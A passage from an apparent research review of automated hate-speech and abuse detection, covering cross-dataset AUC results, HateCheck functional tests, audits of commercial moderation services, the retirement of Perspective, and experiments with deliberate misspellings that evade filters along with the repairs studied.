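The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common hate speech is, so it measures how well a model separates the two classes but not how many false alarms an operator would get. In the table, "own" is the AUC on held-out messages from the training dataset, and "others" is the average AUC on the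 other four datasets.

| Training dataset | BERT, own | BERT, others | RoBERTa, own | RoBERTa, others | Gemma 3 27B, own | Gemma 3 27B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| HateXplain | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Stormfront | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Gemma 3 27B, an open LLM from Google, has about 250 times as many parameters as the smaller version of BERT. It was only slightly better than BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data, but it kept much more of its performance on unfamiliar data. Size does not guarantee this, since the score of Mistral 24B, another LLM, fell from 0.92 to 0.66 after fine-tuning on HateXplain, which put it below BERT.

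Girón and colleagues also prompted eight LLMs to say whether each message was hate speech, without training them on any labelled messages. On HateXplain, the LLMs' AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.66, against 0.87 for a BERT fine-tuned on that dataset. A fairer comparison is with a BERT trained on a different dataset, since neither model has then seen the test set's labels. In that comparison, the prompted Gemma 3 27B beat BERT on four of the five test sets and lost on HateXplain. None of the eight LLMs had more than 27 billion parameters, so these results may understate what the leading commercial models can do.

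The LLMs did better when the researchers split the question into parts. Each LLM answered ten yes-or-no questions about a message, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or merely quotes somebody else's hate speech. A small decision tree trained on labelled messages then turned the answers into a verdict. For Gemma 3 27B, this raised the AUC on HateXplain from 0.61 to 0.80, even though the tree was trained on other datasets. But answering all ten questions took 2.7 seconds per message on one graphics processor, which is slow for live chat.

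Other studies suggest that training an LLM on labelled examples works better than prompting alone. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison on 16 text classification datasets in which fine-tuned BERT-type models beat LLMs prompted with a few examples on most tasks. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that an LLM trained on many hate speech tasks at once matched the best BERT-type systems and often beat them.

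### Detoxify on OLID and HateXplain

Mazzoni and Failla compared five versions of Detoxify with Jev and Laya, the two models that accept written instructions but return probabilities directly. One test set was OLID, about 14,000 tweets, roughly a third of them offensive. The other was the part of HateXplain labelled offensive or normal, without the hateful posts. Detoxify had not been trained on either set, so this too tests it on unfamiliar data.

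On OLID, the best version of Detoxify had an accuracy of 81.0% and an F1 of 0.66. Jev, without any past decisions to consult, had the same F1 but an accuracy of 74.4%. If exactly a third of the tweets are offensive, these figures imply that Detoxify had about 80% precision and 55% recall, while Jev had about 60% precision and 75% recall. At least at the thresholds tested, Detoxify would be better for an operator that blocks messages automatically, and Jev for one that sends them to reviewers.

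Detoxify did much worse on HateXplain, where no version exceeded an F1 of 0.57, while Jev reached 0.66. Accuracy was a particularly poor measure of performance on this dataset. Laya, without past decisions, found so few offensive posts that its F1 was 0.11, yet its accuracy of 59.6% was slightly higher than that of any version of Detoxify.

### Threats

Few studies measure threats separately. Das, Banerjee and Saha (2021), in *Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu*, describe the winning entry in a competition that had separate tasks for detecting abuse and threats in tweets. Their best model was a multilingual BERT already fine-tuned on Arabic hate speech. It scored an F1 of 0.88 for abuse but only 0.55 for threats. A multilingual BERT without the Arabic training scored 0.84 and 0.47, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.76 and 0.25.

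Das and colleagues blame the rarity of threats. About half of the test tweets in the abuse task were abusive, but only 18% of those in the threat task were threatening. Rarity does lower F1, because the same false positive rate produces more false alarms for each threat found. But at that frequency, a classifier that caught 88% of threats and wrongly flagged 12% of other tweets would still have an F1 of about 0.73. The model's AUC, which rarity does not directly affect, also fell from 0.92 to 0.81. The model was therefore worse at separating threats from other tweets than at separating abusive tweets from the rest, though this may be partly because it had fewer threats to learn from.

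The labels may also have made the task harder. The paper cites Twitter's policy on glorifying violence for its definition of a threatening tweet, but a tweet can glorify violence without threatening anyone.

*Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) also reports a lower F1 for threats than for other categories and attributes it to their rarity. Its classifier often confused threats with hate, harassment and other offensive messages, because the words are similar and the difference depends on earlier chat and what is happening in the game. For example, "I'm coming for you" is routine between opponents in a shooting game. An operator that cares mainly about threats therefore shouldn't rely on a classifier's overall score for abuse.

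### Why the scores are too high

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six datasets and found the worst problems in the most frequently used one, Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of racist and sexist tweets. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. When researchers split such a collection at random, tweets by the same people end up in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well by learning how a few individuals write.

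Some systems directly used information about the people who wrote the messages. Mishra and colleagues report that adding a profile of each user's place in the social network raised F1 for sexism on this dataset from 0.72 to 0.83. Wiegand and colleagues expect such information to help much less in practice, where abuse comes from many more people.

Keyword searches had also skewed the dataset's topics. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "announcer" occurred almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.80 to 0.75.

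The problem carries over when researchers combine old datasets. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), RoBERTa achieved an F1 of 0.93 on a collection that includes the Waseem and Hovy tweets and those of Davidson and colleagues. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports 99.99% accuracy on one dataset. People disagree about far more than one abuse label in 10,000, so a score that high probably means the classifier has learned something peculiar to the dataset.

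Test data sometimes leak into training. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2017 system that scored 0.93 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets after its developers adjusted its word representations on the entire dataset, including the test tweets.

A test set can also share the biases of the training set. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets called tweets in African-American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. If annotators wrongly labelled such tweets abusive in both the training and test sets, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

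Most of these test sets contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic, which inflates precision. The transformer in *MISO-BR* caught 82.2% of misogynistic messages and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the others. If π is the share of messages that are misogynistic, its precision is:

precision = 0.822π / (0.822π + 0.156(1 − π))

Precision is 84% when half of the messages are misogynistic, 14% when 3% are, and about 0.5% when 0.1% are. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, which is why a test on a representative day of tweets is valuable.

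Testing on a second dataset exposes some of these faults. The classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 0.80 on that dataset but 0.53 to 0.62 on the five others. But a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments did almost as well on a more representative set of tweets (0.86) as one trained on those tweets (0.87). The Wikipedia comments and these tweets were both sampled almost at random, and about three quarters of the abusive messages in each dataset contained an openly abusive word.

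Part of any loss comes from datasets defining abuse differently. Annotators for Davidson and colleagues tended to label sexist tweets as merely offensive, while sexism is the larger of the two abusive categories in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. A classifier that learned the first standard correctly would appear to make many mistakes when tested against the second. Language also changes over time, and Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on recent comments outperformed one trained on older ones.

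An operator therefore needs labelled messages from its own service, both for testing and for further training. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) studies a way to reduce the cost of labelling. An LLM labels messages from the new service, BERT learns from those labels, and people then label a limited number of additional messages.

### When a word list is the better tool

A classifier's advantage over a word list can disappear on messages from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Mishra and colleagues report an F1 of 0.64 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets for a system based on an automatically expanded list of abusive words. The classifiers that Wiegand and colleagues trained on five other datasets scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on the same tweets. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that a new service with no labelled messages of its own may lose little by starting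 with a list.

A list is also the better choice for a few expressions that are abusive in almost any context, and for a new slur that an operator wants to block immediately. Davidson and colleagues recommend a short, precise list over a long one that catches more. With a list, the operator can tell a sender which word caused a block, and *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) argues that this matters most where detection may lead to punishment. But lists miss some abuse. In *Machine learning and semantic analysis of in-game chat for cyberbullying* (2019), simple word matching produced few false alarms for racism but missed racist messages whose words were not on the list.

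Many operators use both a word list and a classifier. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) describes game publishers and large platforms that combine rules, classifiers and human review, and a bank can pair a list with a model to screen payment descriptions. The simplest arrangement blocks or reports a message if either the list or the classifier flags it. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, while a short list wrongly flags 0.5%. Together they catch at least 80% and wrongly flag at most 5.5%. The list adds few false alarms, but it can't correct the classifier's own. Requiring both to flag a message would reduce false alarms, but would always miss veiled threats such as "Watch your back tonight", which contain no listed words.

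The developer can instead give the list's matches to the classifier as extra input. In the Brazilian study, a simple classifier that used the listed expressions as well as all the other words caught 83% of offensive comments, ten percentage points more than with the list alone, while its precision fell by only one point. Its F1 was slightly higher than BERT's, although it benefited from the same overlap between the list and the test comments. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes a system that keeps adding related terms to its list and pairs it with a modified BERT. The paper reports 86% precision and 93% recall for hate speech, and lower accuracy with the original fixed list than with the updated ones.

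There is less evidence that word lists help LLMs. *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) added relevant keywords to a prompt for classifying Bengali messages, and the share classified correctly rose from 57.5% to 59.8%. The test had only 174 messages, so only four more were classified correctly.

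## Tests built to find specific mistakes

An overall score on a labelled test set shows how often a classifier is wrong, but not which kinds of message it gets wrong. Functional testing, a method from software engineering, identifies those kinds. Researchers write many short sentences, each meant to check one ability, and include harmless sentences that closely resemble the abusive ones. For example, a classifier should flag "I hate immigrants", but if it also flags "I love immigrants", it may be reacting to the word "immigrants" alone.

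### How HateCheck works

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the most widely used set of this kind for hate speech. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that monitor online hate or support its targets. One interviewee complained that when people quote a hateful statement to criticise it, the quotation "will get picked up by the system". The researchers listed 59 abilities to test and kept 29, dropping those that can only be judged within a conversation and those on which people disagree, such as recognising hateful humour.

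Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones. Most sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences averaging about nine words, 69% of them hateful.

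HateCheck covers only hate speech, which is narrower than abuse. Under its labels, a threat like "I will hurt you" counts as non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. A bank or game company would want to catch that message, so an operator that filters for abuse in general should relabel such cases before using the test set.

### The first results

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of BERT, one on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset and one on the Founta dataset of about 100,000 tweets. In December 2020, they also tested Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases each system got right.

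| Test | Correct decision | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Flag | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Implicit insult ("[group] belong in a zoo") | Flag | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate using a slur | Flag | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Digits in place of letters | Flag | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |
| Spaces between letters | Flag | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
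| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Pass | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Pass | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Pass | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Pass | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

The two BERT models caught most direct threats but fewer than half of the messages with digits in place of letters or spaces between letters. Spacing out a word turns it into a string of single-letter tokens, which rarely appear that way in BERT's training data. Perspective did better on both changes but missed about a quarter of the spaced-out messages and nearly a third of those with digits.

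A fourth system, the commercial filter SiftNinja, correctly allowed 96.2% of the negated hate because it flagged very little. It caught only 9.0% of all the hateful cases. A high score on one of these tests therefore means little without the score on the opposite test.

The tests also revealed differences between models that were not visible in ordinary scores. On held-out tweets from their own datasets, the two BERT models had almost the same F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes (0.71 and 0.70). Yet the model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 79% of the sentences that merely mentioned a group, while the model trained on the Founta tweets flagged 41%. The Davidson model classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The labels probably explain this, since the Davidson annotators tended to call sexist tweets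 offensive rather than hateful. The Founta model did worst on sentences about disabled people, classifying 37% correctly. Because the two models had the same design, their training data must account for most of the difference.

### Reliance on single words

All three systems in the table were nearly always wrong about negated hate. "No Muslim deserves to die" names a group and mentions death, and the systems gave too little weight to the word "no", which reverses the meaning. Self-attention allows a transformer to combine these words, but if few of the fine-tuning messages contain negated hate, a classifier can reach a low loss without learning what negation does.

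In the slur tests, the Davidson model flagged 60.4% of the hateful uses and 60.5% of the reclaimed ones, so it hardly separated them. The Founta model and Perspective flagged reclaimed uses more often than hateful ones. The two tests contain different mixes of slurs, so the comparison is rough. The Davidson model flagged none of the reclaimed uses of one slur for women but all of the reclaimed uses of three slurs for gay and queer people, so it seems to have learned a fixed label for each slur.

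Röttger and colleagues find the results for swearing more encouraging. The same three systems caught 73% to 100% of hateful sentences with profanity and labeled at least 98% of harmless ones, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, as non-hateful. That suggests they can distinguish hateful from harmless uses of a swear word. But only the hateful sentences name a group, so a system that reacted mainly to group names could produce much the same result.

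### Other languages

In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the set to ten languages, with 36,582 cases written by native speakers. They tested XLM-T, a multilingual transformer pretrained on 198 million tweets, after fine-tuning it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It correctly classified at most 44% of the negated hate cases in any language, and about 10% of the Arabic cases that criticized hate speech.

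It handled altered spelling much better than the English BERT models did. Depending on the language, it caught 72% to 95% of messages with digits in place of letters and 58% to 90% of those with added spaces, with Polish lowest on both. Pretraining on tweets, where odd spelling is common, may have helped. But some of the high figures come from flagging too much. In Hindi, where it caught 90% of messages with added spaces, it also flagged half of the neutral sentences about protected groups.

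*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Among the models used without further training, OpenAI's o3, since superseded, had the highest F1, ranging from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. Negation and criticism of hate were again among the hardest tests.

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned several open models on existing hate speech datasets and ran them on a related test set for Singapore's languages, which includes disguised spellings in Mandarin and in Singlish, the local form of English. After fine-tuning, the F1 of Google's Gemma rose from 0.74 to 0.86 in Singlish but fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in Mandarin. They suspect that the Mandarin training data contained few of the disguised spellings. If so, fine-tuning on ordinary messages can make a model worse at classifying disguised ones.

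### Current language models on HateCheck

An LLM can catch most hate speech with altered spelling and still wrongly flag messages that quote hate speech to criticize it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three older models, averaged over prompts with different definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 missed only 6% of hateful messages with digits in place of letters and 8% of those with added spaces, but wrongly flagged 94% of the messages that quoted hate speech to criticize it. Mistral missed 27% and 33% of the altered messages, respectively, and wrongly flagged 77% of the critical quotations.

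The newest models have closed most of these gaps. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four inexpensive LLMs from Chinese developers on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95% and 97%. The 2020 figures work out to 69% for Perspective and 56% to 57% for the BERT models. But HateCheck has been public for years, so the new models may have seen its sentences in training, and some of the gain could be memorization.

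Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of one individual, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This weakness also explains some of the misspelled sentences that Hy4 missed. It tended to miss the same sentences in standard spelling, so the misspelling was often not the cause.

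Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank slightly, but the change could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigrants by name, and Hy4 now missed 13 statements about them that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition left them out. An operator who pastes a legal definition into a prompt could likewise lose protection for a group that the definition does not name.

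Even with the definition, DeepSeek did not count "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech, because the threat was aimed at an individual. That reading is arguable, but it would let a death threat through a filter that looked only for hate speech. All four models shared 26 errors, and in 24 of them the models flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels harmless. A filter for abusive messages should flag that sentence, so these are errors only by HateCheck's narrower standard.

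Some models still misjudge quotations. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to criticise it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation marks but still gave the quoted words as the reason for the flag.

### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

HateCheck has only 81 examples of reclaimed slurs, all in invented sentences. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts containing one of three slurs for black people, gay people or women. Most of the posts came from Twitter or an existing hate speech dataset. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. Chance and Chang compared the majority view with the verdicts of four general LLMs and four systems built for moderation.

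Agreement was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against black people, kappa was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, a model designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Most systems were less accurate than simply labeling every post as reclaimed, which would have been right 59% of the time.

Adding an explanation of reclaimed language to the prompt helped some models and harmed others. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most, with its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But the scores it gave fell for both kinds of post, so it had mostly become more lenient. The annotators also had an advantage over a filter that sees only the text, because they were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. The general models in the study, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so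 the results may not hold for the models that did well on HateCheck.

### Five commercial services

Many operators buy moderation as a service and cannot inspect the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each about half hateful. ToxiGen consists largely of implicitly hateful, machine-written statements, and SBIC of real posts with implied stereotypes. HateXplain has short, explicit posts. Civil Comments has explicit comments averaging 48 words, so it is the least like single-sentence messages.

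In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmless messages wrongly flagged and the second is the percentage of hateful messages missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 44 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| Google Natural Language | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 77 / 4 | 58 / 2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 41 / 9 | 17 / 26 |
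| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 61 / 10 | 20 / 28 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 42 / 21 | 3 / 21 |

One figure looks wrong. The audit gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen. On a test where half the examples are hateful, that would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones, not 33%.

Every service missed a large share of implicit hate on at least one of the first two datasets. On the short, explicit posts of HateXplain, the problem was mostly false alarms, and every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Thresholds account for some of these errors. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate. Changing the threshold would not have fixed Google's service on HateXplain, where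 its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

To measure how much scores depended on identity words, the auditors swapped the name of a minority for that of a majority group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most minority names raised the score. The effect was strongest for words for gay people, though "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average and "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05. Names for Latin American groups often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The bias probably comes from the training data, as with the toxicity classifiers that Unitary set out to correct. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for one of these minorities were labelled hate speech.

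ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

The auditors also read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by apparent cause. Factual descriptions and neutral sentences that named a group made up 22% to 53% of the false alarms, depending on the service. Criticism of hate speech made up 6% to 9%, reclaimed slurs up to 10%, and dialect, including African-American English, 1% to 7%. Among the missed messages, 19% to 28% were hateful only by implication, and others referred to a group by an unfamiliar name. The two people who sorted the errors agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6), so small differences between services are unreliable.

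### The end of Perspective

Perspective appears in both HateCheck and the commercial audit because researchers long treated it as the standard measure of toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. By 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment sections of the *New York Times*.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective: 83 compared other systems with it, 50 measured toxicity in online discussion, 61 evaluated the output of language models, and 29 removed toxic text from the models' training data. The last two uses can hide each other's errors. If Perspective wrongly flags African-American English, filtering with it removes that dialect from the training data, and a model that then avoids the dialect gets a better toxicity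 score.

The measure was also less stable than its users assumed, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving researchers a version number to cite. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored a popular set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only about 200 went the other way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this roughly halved the number of toxic prompts, and rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

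Scores were not comparable across languages either. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a Hindi insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody can check a published score by running the text again, or add new messages to a study of toxicity over time and score them on the same scale. Benchmarks that require a Perspective score for each new output will stop working as designed.

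Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. A researcher can run a replacement on the same texts and see how its scores differ. However, the archive holds identifiers instead of the texts, so it will become less useful as posts disappear from the original sources. Each of the obvious replacements also has drawbacks. Detoxify can be downloaded and kept unchanged, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, and changes of that kind caused Perspective's scores to drift.

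### Frequency and senders who adapt

HateCheck uses a chosen number of cases for each test, so its totals don't reflect how often each kind of message occurs. Criticism of hate speech makes up 27% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, but surely far less of ordinary traffic. In the commercial audit, mishandled negation accounted for at most 5% of the false alarms, even though the classifiers tested in 2020 nearly always got negation wrong. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3% of the missed hate. Both shares come from research datasets, whose writers mostly had no filter to evade, so the shares could be much higher on a service that blocks messages.

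A model can do well on HateCheck and still have low precision in use, because hate is rare in ordinary traffic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, on real tweets, GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks that weakness. This limit matters most for evasion, because the altered spellings in HateCheck are fixed, and Röttger and colleagues chose them without seeing how any classifier responded, while a sender whose message is blocked can try again. Perspective missed 26% of the messages with added spaces. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of getting through, a sender with three attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts at the same message are not independent, and a sender who learns from each failure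 could do better, so measuring the risk requires experiments in which somebody chooses the changes to defeat the filter.

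## Experiments with deliberate misspelling, and the repairs

In many of the experiments below, researchers alter the words most likely to mark a message as abusive, and sometimes keep only the versions that got past a filter. Classifiers do much worse on these messages, although people can usually still read them. Most repairs work well against the kinds of misspelling their developers anticipated, but there is little evidence that they work against other kinds.

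### What a misspelling does to the input

If a sender writes "See you tomorow", a reader may not notice the missing "r", but a word list that contains "tomorrow" no longer finds a match. The operator could add the misspelling to the list, but about 440 strings are one typing error away from "tomorrow", counting a missing, extra or wrong letter and a swap of two neighbouring letters. Digits, symbols and spaces add many more.

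A transformer has a different problem, because it splits unfamiliar words into pieces whose vectors may be unrelated to the intended word. BERT normally receives "tomorrow" as a single token. If "tomorow" isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. The result might be "tom", "oro" and "w". BERT learned its vector for "tom" from other uses of those letters, many of them people's names, so the vector has nothing to do with days. Self-attention can still recover the meaning from nearby words such as "See you", or from the sequence of pieces if it appeared often enough in training. But BERT's pretraining text came from books and Wikipedia, where misspellings are uncommon.

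Learning one misspelling also helps little with the next. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, make this point about fastText, which also represents words by their parts. Swapping two letters changes each word's parts differently, so a classifier may have no consistent pattern to learn.

A model that reads individual characters, or the bytes that encode them, doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, so "tomorow" differs from "tomorrow" by only one missing character. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a byte-level transformer that Jigsaw put into production. It outperformed the comparison models in tests that included human-readable obfuscation. But a letter from another alphabet that looks like "o" has different bytes, so even this model has to learn the resemblance from examples.

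### Random errors

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reported that small spelling changes cut Perspective's scores for nine rude sentences to 0.20 or less. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) repeated the changes and found that eight of the nine scored above 0.5, so Google had evidently updated the service. Another kind of alteration still brought all nine below 0.4. Jigsaw did not number its versions, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so nobody can tell exactly which model either study tested.

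Abusager and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, measured the effect of random errors on 3,000 tweets. Deleting 5% of the characters lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 0.975 to 0.926. Deleting 10% lowered it to 0.855, and deleting 15% lowered it to 0.762, a total loss of 21.3 points. Replacing or inserting characters at the same rate lowered F1 slightly less. Substituting slang or abbreviations had almost no effect.

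These figures are a poor guide to how easily a filter can be evaded. The task was to sort hateful tweets by target, such as religion or age, with no harmless tweets included. A tweet that moved from one category to another counted as an error, even though a filter would still have blocked it. The F1 on unaltered text was also higher than RoBERTa's 0.950 in the main experiment, so some of the 3,000 tweets may have been in its training data.

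More importantly, random noise differs from a deliberate attack because it doesn't target the words that signal abuse. Deleting 15% of characters at random leaves only about 44% of five-letter words intact, so the message becomes hard for people to read too.

### Changes aimed at the telling words

Kurita and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a separate collection of comments to find words associated with toxicity. They then altered those words in two test sets and padded the messages with repeated harmless words. They made these changes without consulting the classifiers under test, so the experiment represents a sender who knows which words sound abusive but gets no feedback from the filter. The table shows the share of toxic messages each classifier caught.

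| Classifier | Wikipedia comments, original | Wikipedia comments, altered | Tweets, original | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 82% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText-based network | 90% | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| BERT | 91% | 60% | 72% | 34% |

Altered spelling caused most of the drop in recall. On the Wikipedia comments, it reduced BERT's recall to 61% on its own, while padding alone reduced it only to 88%. BERT's recall fell more on the tweets, perhaps because a short message contains fewer other clues.

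The changes did not hide the toxicity from people. Ten participants rated 200 comments, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the original and altered versions.

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating a sender who keeps trying. They altered comments in nine ways, seven that change or abbreviate words and two that add text around them, and kept altered comments that got past detectors such as a Llama 3 model. They altered harmless comments in the same ways, so a classifier could not score well just by treating odd spelling as abuse.

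The nine existing detectors tested lost 14% to 36% of the accuracy they had on ordinary text. Average accuracy was 64.7% for Perspective, 62.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 62.8% for the original version of Detoxify. Half the comments in the pool they were drawn from were toxic, so guessing would give about 50%. Perspective did best on inserted symbols (77.2%) and barely better than guessing on abbreviations (50.9%). Because the test over-represents comments that had already evaded a detector, these figures do not measure how often a first attempt at evasion would succeed.

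*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between people and filters. More than 86% of people recognised harmful text that thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1% of the time.

### Korean spelling

Korean offers more ways to disguise a word than English does. Its letters combine into square syllable blocks, so a writer can change part of a block and keep roughly the same sound or appearance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, built KOTOX, a dataset based on 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They made three altered versions of each pair, combining two, three or four kinds of obfuscation. They based their obfuscation rules on reviews that Korean speakers had disguised on travel and map sites.

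Lee and colleagues then measured how often HateBERT misclassified sentences with each kind of change. The error ratio was 0.27 for respellings that keep the sound, 0.29 both for look-alike characters and for words written in another script or borrowed from another language, 0.35 for altered spacing or syllable order, and 0.36 for inserted symbols and emoji. Lee and colleagues suggest that changes to spacing and order cause more errors because they disturb the boundaries between tokens.

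The ranking is less certain than it looks. Each sentence contained at least two kinds of change, so an error counted against one kind may have been due to another. HateBERT had also trained on the same kinds of obfuscation before the test, so the ratios reflect only the errors that remained after that training. Finally, HateBERT is an English model, and its F1 was only 0.77 on ordinary Korean sentences, compared with 0.72 on the obfuscated ones, so many of its errors probably had little to do with obfuscation.

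After training on ordinary Korean sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, had an F1 of 0.95 on ordinary text and 0.54 on obfuscated text. Half of the sentences were toxic, so the second figure is little better than guessing. Yet three native speakers restored 500 of the obfuscated sentences almost completely. Their versions scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share.

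### Normalisation

The most direct repair is to restore the standard spelling before the message reaches the classifier. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested this on a Polish transformer that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their program replaces look-alike letters, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. The classifier needs no further training.

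Researchers altered 520 requests to a chatbot in six ways and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. Macro F1 was 0.496 on the unaltered requests.

| Change | Macro F1, not normalised | Macro F1, normalised |
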